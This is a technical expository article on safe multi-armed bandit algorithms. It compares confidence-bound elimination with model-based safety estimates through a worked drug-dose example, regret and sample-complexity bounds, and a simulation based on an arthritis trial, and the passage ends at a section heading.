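# Ruling out unsafe arms in bandit problems: elimination by confidence bounds and model-based safety estimates

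## The safe bandit problem and two ways to rule out an arm

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm picks one of several options, called *arms* (named after the levers of slot machines), and observes a noisy reward from that arm only. It has to divide its rounds between arms that have given high rewards so far and arms it has little data on. In the *safe* bandit problem, each round also produces a noisy measurement of the chosen arm's risk, and an arm is unsafe if its average risk is above a known threshold. The algorithm starts with no information about which arms are unsafe.

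The usual motivation is drug trials, where the arms are drugs or doses, the reward is a patient's response and the risk is a side effect. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) give the example of database tuning, where the arms are configurations and an engineer wants short response times without a high chance of system-wide failure. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) describe a company choosing how to send app notifications, which can raise activity but also drive customers to opt out.

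Two families of methods rule out unsafe arms. Elimination methods try each arm and drop it once the data show that it is unsafe. Model-based methods estimate risk across all arms and try only those that qualify as safe under that estimate. Each label combines two separate design choices, and several algorithms use combinations that fit neither label.

### A dose-finding example

Suppose a hospital tests four doses of a new drug, one patient at a time. After each patient, the algorithm records whether the patient responded (reward 1 or 0) and whether the patient had a serious side effect (risk 1 or 0). The doctors accept an average risk of at most 0.30. The algorithm is not given the true averages, which are as follows.

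| Dose | Average reward | Average risk | Safety gap | Reward gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | safe |
| 40 mg | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | best safe arm |
| 80 mg | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | unsafe |
| 120 mg | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | unsafe |

A safe bandit problem has K arms. Arm k has average reward μₖ and average risk νₖ, both between 0 and 1, and the risk threshold is α. The best safe arm has the highest average reward, μ*, among the arms with νₖ ≤ α. An arm's *safety gap* is |νₖ − α|, and its *reward gap* is μ* − μₖ. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) use this formulation in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, apart from small differences in the signs of the gaps. They note that a placebo with no reward and no risk guarantees at least one safe arm.

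The 80 mg dose has a negative reward gap. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that only an unsafe arm can have one, because a safe arm with a higher reward would itself be the best safe arm. Therefore only evidence about the dose's risk can rule it out, however much reward data there is.

The threshold limits only an average, so it doesn't guarantee any individual patient's safety. The 40 mg dose is safe by definition, but one in five patients who take it still has a serious side effect.

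### Regret and best-arm identification

Algorithms for this problem pursue one of two goals. The first is low *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best safe arm. Giving 20 mg to 100 patients adds 100 × 0.20 = 20 to the regret, an expected loss of 20 responses. A plain sum of reward gaps doesn't work for unsafe arms, since each patient on 80 mg would lower the total by 0.10. Chen and colleagues fix this by counting, for each trial, the larger of the reward gap and the excess of risk over the threshold. A patient on 80 mg then adds 0.10, and a patient on 120 mg adds 0.30.

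In *best-arm identification*, the algorithm eventually stops and names an arm. It must name the best safe arm with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen error rate δ, in as few trials as possible. Shortfalls along the way do not count. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) draws the same contrast between cumulative reward and finding the single best decision. A hospital that treats its own patients while it learns cares about regret. A clinical trial meant to choose a dose for future patients is closer to best-arm identification, though its organisers will also care what happens to the people enrolled. The two goals call for different behaviour, because an algorithm with low regret soon gives most patients the dose that looks best and so gathers little further evidence about the others.

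### How many trials settle whether an arm is safe

Both goals require the algorithm to place an arm's average risk above or below the threshold, and the standard tool for this is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Let ν̂ be the average of n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with true mean ν. The inequality, in the form in which it appears in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025), is

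P(|ν̂ − ν| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The range from ν̂ − ε to ν̂ + ε is a *confidence interval*, which contains the true average risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The data show that the arm is unsafe if the interval's lower end lies above α, and safe if its upper end lies at or below α.

Now take an unsafe arm with safety gap Γ, so that ν = α + Γ. When the interval contains ν, the observed average is at least ν − ε, and the lower end of the interval is at least ν − 2ε. The lower end therefore clears the threshold as soon as 2ε < Γ, which means

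n > 2 ln(2/δ) / Γ².

The same calculation applies to a safe arm, with the direction reversed. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 7.38. The 120 mg dose, with a gap of 0.30, needs 82 patients, while the 80 mg dose, with a gap of 0.10, needs 738. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed. These figures are guarantees, and a typical run is shorter. If the observed average equals the true one, the interval for 80 mg excludes the threshold after about 185 patients.

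The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that Hoeffding's inequality applies directly only if the number of trials of an arm is fixed in advance, whereas a bandit algorithm decides whether to try an arm again based on earlier results. The simplest fix is to require the intervals to hold for every arm and every possible number of trials at once, and to divide δ among all those cases. With four arms and up to 3,000 trials of each, there are 12,000 cases, and the requirement for 80 mg rises from 738 patients to 2,617. This is only about three and a half times as many patients, because the requirement depends on the number of cases through a logarithm. Cai and Kandasamy instead let the logarithm grow with n, which removes the need for a fixed horizon.

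Better statistical methods can improve the constants but not the dependence on the gap. For Gaussian observations with variance one, Cai and Kandasamy prove that any algorithm with error rate δ needs at least 2H ln(1/(2.4δ)) trials on average to identify the best safe arm, where H is the sum over arms of the inverse squared gaps that the algorithm has to resolve. An exception is a threshold of zero risk, where a single bad outcome proves an arm unsafe. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows that an arm with average risk ν is then ruled out after 1/ν trials on average, or about ten trials for an arm that fails one time in ten.

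### Burden of proof and source of evidence

A confidence interval often straddles the threshold, so the algorithm needs a rule for such arms. Suppose each dose has gone to 100 patients and the observed averages equal the true ones. Taking each interval by itself at δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.136, which gives intervals of 0 to 0.24 for 20 mg, 0.06 to 0.34 for 40 mg, 0.26 to 0.54 for 80 mg, and 0.46 to 0.74 for 120 mg. An *optimistic safety test* allows an arm until the data show that it is unsafe, so it still allows 80 mg, which is unsafe, along with 20 and 40 mg. A *pessimistic safety test* forbids an arm until the data show that it is safe, so it allows only 20 mg and still withholds 40 mg, the best safe dose.

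*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) defines both tests for any kind of risk model. Its algorithm keeps the set of risk functions consistent with the data. The optimistic set contains every arm that is safe under at least one of these functions, and the pessimistic set, or *certified safe set*, contains every arm that is safe under all of them. With high probability, the optimistic set includes every safe arm but may also include unsafe ones, while the pessimistic set includes only safe arms but may omit some.

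An algorithm can judge each arm by its own trials, as in the calculation above, or use a *safety estimator*, a model that predicts the risk of one arm from data on others. In the dose example, risk is proportional to dose, at 0.005 per milligram. An algorithm that assumes proportionality can multiply its interval for 20 mg by four to get an interval for 80 mg, without giving anyone 80 mg. This also multiplies the error by four, so showing that 80 mg is unsafe from 20 mg data alone takes sixteen times as many patients, 11,805 instead of 738, but none of them receives an unsafe dose. The method depends on the assumption of proportionality, because if risk jumps above 60 mg, the algorithm can't detect it from 20 mg data, however many patients it includes.

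Algorithms exist for all four combinations of burden of proof and source of evidence. Chen and colleagues apply the optimistic test to each arm's own record and then play the most promising arm that passes. They call this scheme doubly optimistic because it is also optimistic about rewards. Their *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) extends the scheme to a linear model, in which an arm is a list of features and its risk is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) also uses a linear model, but with the pessimistic test. Its algorithm starts with random choices from a restricted set of safe actions and enlarges that set as the estimate improves. SafeOpt, from 2015, does something similar with a Gaussian process, a flexible model in which nearby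 settings tend to have similar risk.

The remaining combination seems to exclude untried arms permanently. An untried arm has an interval from 0 to 1, so it fails the pessimistic test and never gets the trials that could narrow the interval. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by applying the test to random mixtures of arms. Suppose 20 mg is known to have risk 0.10 and an untried arm is treated as having the worst possible risk, 1. A lottery that assigns the untried arm to two patients in nine and 20 mg to the rest then has an average risk of at most 0.30. Because this limit applies only to the average, a patient who draws the untried arm may face a higher risk.

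| | Evidence from the arm's own trials | Evidence from a model shared across arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic test** | Chen and colleagues: separate arms | Chen and colleagues: linear model |
| **Pessimistic test** | Pacchiano and colleagues: mixtures with a known safe arm | Amani and colleagues: linear model with known safe actions |

"Elimination" usually refers to the top left cell and "model-based safety" to the bottom right. These cells differ in both the burden of proof and the model, so either or both may cause a difference in performance.

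### Why an untried arm cannot be cleared without risk

No algorithm can always find every safe arm without ever trying an unsafe one. A fifth arm in the example shows why. This arm is a different drug, X, which nobody has tried and whose risk has no assumed connection with that of the four doses. The average risk of X is 0.10 in world S and 0.90 in world U. The two worlds are otherwise identical, and X has an average reward of 0.90 in both.

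A *violation* is a trial of an unsafe arm. If an algorithm avoids all violations with probability at least 1 − δ in each world, then it tries X with probability at most δ in world U, where X is unsafe. Until it first tries X, all its data come from the four doses, and these data have the same distribution in both worlds. The probability that it ever tries X is therefore the same in world S, at most δ, even though X is safe there.

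So the algorithm cannot learn whether X is safe. With probability at least 1 − δ it never observes X, and its verdict then has the same distribution in both worlds. In at least one of them, the verdict is therefore wrong with probability at least (1 − δ)/2, which for small δ is close to the error rate of a coin toss. The algorithm also loses reward in world S, where every other arm falls short of X by at least 0.30 per patient. Its expected regret after T patients is at least 0.30(1 − δ)T.

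In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove a version for settings where one mistake can do unlimited damage. In each round their algorithm either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Every input lies at distance T from the familiar case, where T is the number of rounds. Committing always earns 1 under one reward function and 1 − LT under the other, where L limits how fast the reward can change with distance. If both functions are equally likely, expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2 for an algorithm that ever commits and T/2 for one that never does, so it grows in proportion to T in both cases.

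To escape this argument, an algorithm has to give up one of the argument's premises. It can accept some violations and try X a limited number of times. Castellano and colleagues take this approach, granting that detecting unsafe arms requires unsafe trials and asking how few are enough. Alternatively, the algorithm can use a model that connects X to arms already tried. A model still needs a starting point, because in the first round there are no data to certify any arm as safe. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" when the limit applies from the first round. The starting point can also come from prior knowledge of the risk curve. If toxicology rules out a slope steeper than 0.015 per milligram, then every dose up to 20 mg is safe under every remaining slope.

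Even a model and a safe starting point together may not be enough. Sridharan and Yoo give an example that can be restated in terms of doses. Suppose risk is proportional to dose, and the only arm known to be safe is a dose of zero. The risk at zero dose is zero whatever the slope, so trials there give no information about the slope. The algorithm can therefore never certify a higher dose as safe, and it stays at zero for ever. They also prove a general version. Suppose that exact knowledge of risk inside some safe set would not certify any arm outside it, and that every arm in the set is worse than the best safe arm by at least c. An algorithm that starts from that set and must stay safe in every round then has regret of at least cT over T rounds. For this reason, model-based methods are often designed for a more limited goal. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*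 (2024), for instance, searches for the best setting reachable from its safe starting point through safe evaluations alone, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall.

### Samples, violations and phases

Every method has some drawback, so anyone comparing methods has to specify which drawbacks they count. The simplest to measure is the number of samples, which follows the 1/gap² rule. Violations can be measured by their number or by their total excess risk. Giving 50 patients 80 mg causes 50 violations, with a total excess risk of 50 × 0.10 = 5. Giving 20 patients 120 mg causes only 20 violations, but their total excess risk is 20 × 0.30 = 6. An algorithm can therefore look better on one measure and worse on the other.

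The limit on violations can itself be hard or soft. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, give the usual definitions. Under *hard constraints* the algorithm must respect the threshold in every round, with high probability. Under *soft constraints* it may exceed the threshold, but its cumulative excess,

V = Σₜ max(0, νₜ − α),

must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, where νₜ is the average risk of the choice in round t. The maximum with zero prevents very safe rounds from paying for unsafe ones.

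An older line of work, known as bandits with knapsacks, lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones because it limits only the total risk over all rounds. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) distinguishes this work from "safe bandits", a name it reserves for problems where the limit applies in every round. Chen and colleagues show the difference with two arms, one with reward 0.5 and no risk, and the other with reward 1 that harms every patient. If the average risk over 1,000 patients can be at most 0.30, the best plan gives the harmful treatment to 300 of them.

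Hard constraints require a safe starting point and also increase regret. Bollini and colleagues report that the best achievable regret under hard constraints grows as √T/λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the margin by which the known safe choice stays below the threshold. The factor 1/λ is 5 when starting from 20 mg (λ = 0.20) and 10 when starting from 40 mg (λ = 0.10). Under soft constraints this factor disappears, but violations grow roughly as √T. Chen and colleagues defend soft constraints by arguing that a treatment slightly above the threshold has almost the same effect on a patient as one slightly below it, and that the threshold limits only an average in any case. This argument is persuasive for nausea or a small drop in a liver-function score, but not for the irreversible harms that Liaw and Plaut consider, where even one trial may be too many.

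The last measure of an algorithm is its number of *phases*, the batches of trials that it plans together before updating its decisions. If a side effect takes six weeks to appear, a method that updates after every patient is impractical, however few patients it needs. The number of phases can stay small even when the number of samples is large. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021), the algorithm halves its tolerance each phase, and its search for an arm's safety limit ends by phase log₂(8/ε), rounded up, where ε is the final tolerance. The limit is seven phases for ε = 0.10 and eight for ε = 0.05, although the tighter tolerance takes about four times as many trials by the 1/gap² rule. Bollini and colleagues start from a scheme without a fixed timetable, in which a phase lasts until the chosen arm's number of trials has doubled. With four arms and 1,000 patients, each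 arm's count can double at most about ten times, so the algorithm revises its plan a few dozen times at most.

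## Dropping arms as evidence of risk builds up

The doubly optimistic algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in 2022 applies the optimistic safety test to each arm's own record, so it can find unsafe arms only by trying them.

### The doubly optimistic rule

The algorithm plays each arm once. In every later round it does the following:

1. It computes a lower confidence bound Lₖ on the average risk of each arm k.
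2. It forms the permitted set, which contains every arm with Lₖ ≤ α.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound Uₖ on the average reward of each permitted arm and plays the arm with the highest one.

Both bounds rely on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two yes-or-no variables with averages a and b is

d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The function d(a, b) measures how strongly each observation, on average, counts against a true average of b when the data have average a. For an arm with n trials and observed average risk ν̂, the risk bound Lₖ is the smallest q for which n·d(ν̂, q) ≤ γₜ, where t is the current round and γₜ = ln t + 3 ln ln t. The reward bound Uₖ is the largest value that satisfies the same condition for the reward data. Because d(a, b) is at least 2(a − b)², these bounds are never looser than Hoeffding bounds with the same γₜ. Chen and colleagues simplify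 γₜ to ln t in their simulations, and the calculations below do the same.

Suppose each of the four doses from the earlier example has been given to 100 patients, and the observed averages equal the true ones. The threshold is 0.30.

| Dose | Lower bound on risk | Permitted | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 0.03 | yes | 0.47 |
| 40 mg | 0.09 | yes | 0.67 |
| 80 mg | 0.24 | yes | 0.76 |
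| 120 mg | 0.43 | no | not needed |

The next patient receives 80 mg, which is unsafe. If the observed averages stay at their true values, about 180 more patients receive it after that. The algorithm switches to 40 mg only after about 280 patients have taken 80 mg, when the lower bound on that dose's risk rises above 0.30.

### Why a dropped arm can return

A dropped arm can return, because the algorithm rebuilds the permitted set in every round. The arm produces no new data while it is excluded, but ln t keeps growing, so its lower bound on risk slowly falls. Once that bound has fallen back to 0.30, the algorithm permits the arm again. At that point, the upper bound on reward for 80 mg is still about 0.70, higher than that for 40 mg, so the algorithm gives another patient 80 mg.

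The 80 mg dose is excluded for longer before each return. One extra trial keeps it excluded until t has grown by about 2.3%, which is 14 rounds near round 600 but about 230 rounds near round 10,000. About 408 patients have received 80 mg by round 10,000, and about 479 by round 50,000.

These repeated trials protect against an unlucky start. If 40 mg caused many side effects among its first patients, the algorithm could drop the best safe arm by mistake. If it dropped the arm permanently, the reward would be 0.20 lower for every later patient who received 20 mg instead. With the full γₜ, Chen and colleagues prove that the best safe arm is missing for at most e ln ln T + 4e rounds in expectation, counting from the third round. For T = 50,000, this bound is about 17 rounds.

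Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, proposed almost the same rule two years before Chen and colleagues, who called their approach "surprisingly unstudied". The 2020 paper applies the rule to finance and limits an arm's conditional value at risk, roughly the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Its confidence bounds depend on the total number of rounds T, which the user has to supply, and not on the current round. A dropped arm's bound therefore doesn't change, and the arm stays out unless the permitted set becomes empty, in which case the algorithm plays the arm with the lowest lower bound on risk. This rule is much closer to ordinary elimination. The best safe arm may be lost for good, but the probability is at most 1/T.

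At the end of the run, the algorithm of Kagrecha and colleagues also reports whether any arm was safe. If a safe arm exists, the probability of a wrong report is again at most 1/T. They prove that no algorithm with low regret can make the probability of a wrong report fall exponentially with T across all problems, because such an algorithm gathers too little evidence about the arms it rarely plays.

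### How many trials an unsafe arm receives

In symbols, the regret of Chen and colleagues, which charges each trial the larger of its reward gap and its excess risk, is

R(T) = Σₜ max(μ* − μₜ, νₜ − α),

where μₜ and νₜ are the average reward and risk of the arm played in round t. As Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, points out, this sum is at least as large as the total reward shortfall and at least as large as the total excess risk, even when neither total lets good rounds offset bad ones. A single bound on R(T) therefore limits both.

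For an arm that is both unsafe and inferior to the best safe arm, the main term in the bound on its expected number of trials is

ln T / max( d(μₖ, μ*), d(νₖ, α) ).

If an arm has only one of these faults, only the corresponding divergence remains. The bound on regret is the sum, over all arms, of the number of trials times the regret per trial, and the bound on violations is the total number of trials of unsafe arms. Both bounds grow with the logarithm of T, apart from smaller terms.

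The maximum appears because an arm has to pass two tests to get another trial. It must be in the permitted set, and its reward bound must be the highest there. After about ln T / d(νₖ, α) trials, an unsafe arm's lower bound on risk exceeds the threshold. After about ln T / d(μₖ, μ*) trials, an inferior arm's reward bound falls below μ*. The best safe arm's reward bound is almost always above μ*, so as long as that arm is permitted, the algorithm prefers it. Failing either test is enough to stop the trials, so the larger gap usually decides when they stop. (Strictly, it is the larger divergence, which also depends on where the averages lie between 0 and 1.)

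For the dose example and T = 10,000, the main terms are as follows.

| Dose | Trials until the reward test fails | Trials until the risk test fails | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 112 | never | 112 |
| 80 mg | never | 408 | 408 |
| 120 mg | 1,839 | 48 | 48 |

The reward of 120 mg is 0.05 below that of the best safe arm, so ruling it out would take 1,839 patients with reward data alone, but it takes 48 with risk data. Together, the two unsafe doses account for 456 violations, and the three doses add about 78 to the regret. Because the bound is logarithmic in T, these figures only double if T rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

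Chen and colleagues tested how the larger gap affects regret in simulations of 20,000 rounds with three arms. Regret fell in inverse proportion to the larger gap, and it hardly changed when they divided the smaller differences in reward and risk by ten. However, none of the arms had both a large reward gap and a large excess risk, which is the case where using both kinds of evidence together would help most.

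### The possible factor of two

The same paper proves a lower bound for problems with yes-or-no rewards and risks that are independent of each other. It applies to any algorithm whose trials of each non-optimal arm grow more slowly than every power of T, whatever the problem. For large T, such an algorithm must try arm k at least about

ln T / ( d(μₖ, μ*) + d(νₖ, α) )

times, again counting only the faults that the arm has. The denominator is now a sum where the upper bound has a maximum. A sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so the two bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

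The sum measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the arm is the best choice. For 120 mg to be the best choice, its average reward would have to be above 0.50 and its average risk no higher than 0.30. Every patient provides evidence against both parts of this hypothesis, and independent evidence adds up. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues tests reward and risk separately, so it drops an arm only when the evidence on one of them is conclusive by itself.

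In the dose example, this makes little difference. The two bounds agree for the 20 mg and 80 mg doses, which have one fault each, and differ by less than 3% for the 120 mg dose. The bounds differ most when the two faults are about equally easy to detect. A dose with average reward and average risk both equal to 0.40 would get up to 408 trials by round 10,000, while the lower bound is 216. Chen and colleagues add that their method does not use any dependence between reward and risk, and they leave that improvement to future work.

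Kagrecha and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers dependent outcomes. It depends on how far an arm's distribution is from the nearest one that would be both safe and better than the current best arm. A risk limit can therefore make even a safe inferior arm easier to dismiss, because any alternative distribution that would make it the best arm must also satisfy the limit. Their own algorithm does not benefit from this, because they ignore the dependence between the two estimates in their analysis.

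Recent work has tightened the bounds for related problems. *Pairwise Elimination with Instance-Dependent Guarantees for Bandits with Cost Subsidy* (2025) studies how to find the cheapest arm whose average reward reaches a required level. When that level is known, the paper proves a lower bound on the number of trials of cheap arms that fall short of it, and gives an algorithm that matches the bound. These arms are like the 80 mg dose, which looks attractive but fails the limit. Since the costs are known, the algorithm has to estimate only one quantity per arm and doesn't need to combine two kinds of evidence. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) proves gap-dependent bounds on regret and expected violations for a contextual problem, where the best choice varies with circumstances and a baseline policy replaces the known safe action. For separate arms with unknown reward and unknown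 risk, the factor of two appears to be still open.

### Why random sampling fails at the threshold

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a popular alternative to confidence bounds. It keeps a posterior distribution over each arm's average, showing how plausible each value is given the data. In every round it draws one random value from each posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. Arms that have been tried only a few times have wide posteriors, so they sometimes produce high draws and get played again. In their second algorithm, Chen and colleagues use Thompson sampling for rewards but keep the confidence bound for risk. They prove a regret bound with the same main term.

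The same method fails for risk if the best safe arm lies exactly at the threshold α. The algorithm would draw a random risk for each arm and permit the arm if the draw is at or below α. Suppose the doctors in the dose example lower the threshold to 0.20, the average risk of 40 mg. With more data, the posterior for that dose narrows but stays centred near 0.20, so about half of all draws are above the threshold, however many patients the hospital has treated. In those rounds the algorithm typically falls back on 20 mg and loses 0.20 in reward. Over 10,000 patients the regret is about 0.5 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 1,000, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients.

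Reward sampling avoids this problem because it compares the arms with one another. As the posteriors narrow, the draws for the best arm separate from the rest. But an arm's true average can equal a fixed threshold, and then no amount of data separates the two.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the failure with three arms, each with equal average reward and risk, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They averaged results over 200 runs of 10,000 rounds. With the threshold at 0.5, regret grew linearly. As they raised the threshold, regret fell roughly with the square of the best arm's margin below it, so the naive method is fairly harmless when that margin is large. But a hospital can't rely on a large margin, because it doesn't know the best arm's risk in advance.

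One possible remedy is to permit draws slightly above α. The allowance must shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the best safe arm stays permitted. Choosing it amounts to designing a confidence bound. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues set the allowance to a multiple of the posterior's standard deviation times √(ln t). Multiples of one half or more again led to large linear regret.

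Their third algorithm replaces the random draw with a low quantile of the posterior. It drops an arm only if the posterior probability that the arm is safe is below a small level δₜ, which shrinks over time and is 1/(t + 1) in the simulations. For an arm exactly at the threshold, this probability varies around one half and rarely falls as low as 1/(t + 1) once t is large. For a clearly unsafe arm, it falls that low after enough trials.

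After 40 side effects in 100 patients, the posterior probability that the 80 mg dose has an average risk of at most 0.30 is about 2%. This is above δₜ, which is about 0.25% at round 400, so the quantile rule still permits the dose. If the next patients all receive 80 mg and the observed average stays at 0.40, the quantile rule drops the dose after about 190 patients in total, compared with about 280 for the confidence bound.

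The proof for the quantile rule requires a smaller δₜ, which makes the main term of the bound on trials of an unsafe arm up to one and a half times as large. There is no regret bound for the simpler choice, δₜ = 1/(t + 1). In a separate comparison, the simpler choice gave lower average regret but produced rare, very large outliers, including one of about 2,100. In clinical use, those outliers matter more than a small improvement in average regret.

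For problems with a linear model, *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* keeps the random draws but takes several per round. The number of draws grows with ln T, and the algorithm acts on the draw with the highest predicted reward. The best safe choice therefore needs to look safe in only one draw. If each draw has a 50% chance of this, 14 draws all fail in about one round in 16,000. The paper interprets this resampling as an efficient way to compute the posterior quantiles of Chen and colleagues.

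### The arthritis simulation

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues took response and infection rates from a phase 2 trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. They treated the rates as true averages and simulated 500 runs of about 50,000 rounds with a risk threshold of 0.21.

| Dose | Average reward (response) | Average risk (infection) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 | safe |
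| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 | unsafe |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 | best safe arm |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | safe |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 | unsafe |

The first two response rates appear to be switched, since 34% of patients on placebo and 36% of those on 25 mg responded in the trial. This doesn't affect the comparison of algorithms, which treat the doses as unrelated arms, but it is a reason not to read the results as advice about the drug.

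The algorithm that used sampled rewards and posterior quantiles for risk did best on both regret and violations. The one that used sampled rewards and confidence bounds for risk came next, and the one that used confidence bounds for both came last. The sampling methods' regret varied somewhat more from run to run. Chen and colleagues caution that the simulated outcomes were binary, which suits the priors of the Bayesian methods and may have improved their results. In separate simulations, their confidence-bound algorithm played unsafe arms far less often than earlier methods that mix arms.

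All three algorithms stayed well within the theoretical bounds, whose main terms are 137 ln t for regret and 81 ln t for violations. In the regret formula, the 150 mg dose alone contributes about 124 of the 137. Its reward is only 0.004 below that of 75 mg, and the main term for the number of trials needed to tell them apart is about 337,000, nearly seven times the length of the run. The practical effect is small, because even 50,000 patients on 150 mg would add only 200 to the regret.

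Such a small difference matters more when it concerns safety. At a threshold of 0.20, the 150 mg dose is unsafe by 0.009. Chen and colleagues estimated that they would need runs of 100,000 rounds just to bring the dose below about a third of all trials, so they chose 0.21. They also ran the simulation with a threshold of 0.19, where the dose is unsafe by 0.019. The formula then allows about 9,500 trials of the dose in 50,000 rounds, and the simulated violations rose accordingly. Regret rose only slightly, because each of those trials adds 0.019 to it. They therefore prefer regret to a count of violations, which can become very large when gaps are nearly undetectable.

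The 300 mg dose exceeds the 0.21 threshold by 0.083, more than any other dose. If the observed averages equalled the true ones, the confidence-bound algorithm would need at least about 300 patients on that dose alone to drop it. The original trial enrolled 237 people across all five groups, so a trial of that size would normally end with both unsafe doses still permitted.

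## Removing an arm for its risk or its reward, whichever is quicker to show

In the algorithms so far, every trial measures both reward and risk. In laboratory work, the two are often measured separately. A chemist can test a compound's potency without testing its toxicity, and pays for each test. Cai and Kandasamy (AAAI 2026) study best-arm identification under these conditions. In each round, the algorithm picks an arm and tests either its reward or one of its N safety properties. An arm is safe if its average risk is below the threshold on every property, and the algorithm can also answer that no arm is safe. They measure efficiency by the total number of tests.

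### Two testing orders that waste effort

One plan is to check the safety of every arm and then compare the rewards of the safe ones. Another is to find the arm with the highest reward and then check whether it is safe. Cai and Kandasamy use an example with five arms and one safety property to show that both plans can waste tests. The numbers below are illustrative values that fit their description, with a threshold of 0.50. The number of tests needed is proportional to the inverse squared gap, which is used below to compare the plans.

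| Arm | Average reward | Average risk | Status | Cost of settling its risk | Cost of settling its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | unsafe | 11 | cannot rule it out |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | best safe arm | 25 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | unsafe | 6 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | safe | 25 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | unsafe | 400 | 4 |

Settling the reward for arm 2 means showing that its reward is higher than that of arm 4, the next best safe arm. For arms 3 to 5, it means showing that their rewards are lower than arm 2's.

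Only risk can rule out arm 1, and only reward can rule out arm 4. Either can rule out arms 3 and 5, but arm 3 is much easier to rule out by its risk and arm 5 by its reward. An algorithm that always used the quicker proof would need 11 + 6 + 11 + 4 for the four wrong arms and 25 + 11 for arm 2, about 69 in total.

Checking safety first has a sample complexity of about 490. Most of this comes from arm 5, whose risk is only 0.05 above the threshold, although a few reward tests would have removed it. Finding the highest reward first has a sample complexity of about 950, even if the algorithm reuses all its earlier data. It separates arm 1 from arm 2, then finds that arm 1 is unsafe. It must then separate arm 2 from arm 3, whose rewards differ by 0.05, which takes 400 samples for each arm, although a few safety tests would have removed arm 3.

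The number of wasted samples depends on the problem. For the four doses in the first section, checking safety first takes only about 10% more samples than the shortest proofs, because none of them has both a risk near the threshold and a very low reward.

### What a proof costs

Cai and Kandasamy define two quantities for each arm. The first, θ, is the cost of settling the arm's safety. They set the threshold at ½ for every property, so that

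θ = 1 / (highest average risk − ½)² for an unsafe arm, and

θ = the sum of 1 / (average risk − ½)² over all N properties for a safe arm.

The two formulas differ because one failed property is enough to prove an arm unsafe, but proving it safe requires checking every property. If an arm has three properties with average risks of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, θ is 16, because only the first property has to be shown to fail. If all three averages are 0.25, the arm is safe and θ is 3 × 16 = 48. With 20 such properties, θ would be 320.

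The second quantity, φ, measures how hard it is to judge the arm by its reward. For an arm with a lower reward than the best safe arm, φ is the inverse squared gap between their rewards. For an unsafe arm with a higher reward, φ is infinite. For the best safe arm itself, φ is the inverse squared reward gap to the next best safe arm, or zero if there is no other safe arm.

The lower bound from the first section is 2H ln(1/(2.4δ)), where H is a sum over the arms. A wrong arm adds θ or φ to H, whichever is smaller, except that a wrong arm that is safe always adds φ. The best safe arm adds θ + φ. For the five-arm example and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 291 tests.

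The proof compares the real problem with altered versions in which a different answer is correct. Any algorithm with error rate δ has to gather enough evidence to tell them apart. If an alteration moves an average by d, each test of that average contributes d²/2 to the expected evidence, and the total has to reach at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). To make arm 3 the right answer, an alteration has to raise its reward above that of arm 2 and also lower its risk below the threshold. If the algorithm runs a reward tests and b safety tests on arm 3, it therefore needs

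a/(2φ) + b/(2θ) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

Evidence about an arm's risk and evidence about its reward both count toward removing it, but each test adds to only one of them. The quickest way to gather enough evidence is to spend every test on whichever side needs fewer. Arm 2, in contrast, would be the wrong answer if its reward were below that of arm 4 or if any one of its safety properties failed. The algorithm has to rule out each of these possibilities with separate tests, so the numbers of tests add up.

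Combining the evidence on reward and risk saves nothing when the two are tested separately, so the possible factor of two in Chen and colleagues' work doesn't arise here.

### How the algorithm finds the cheaper proof

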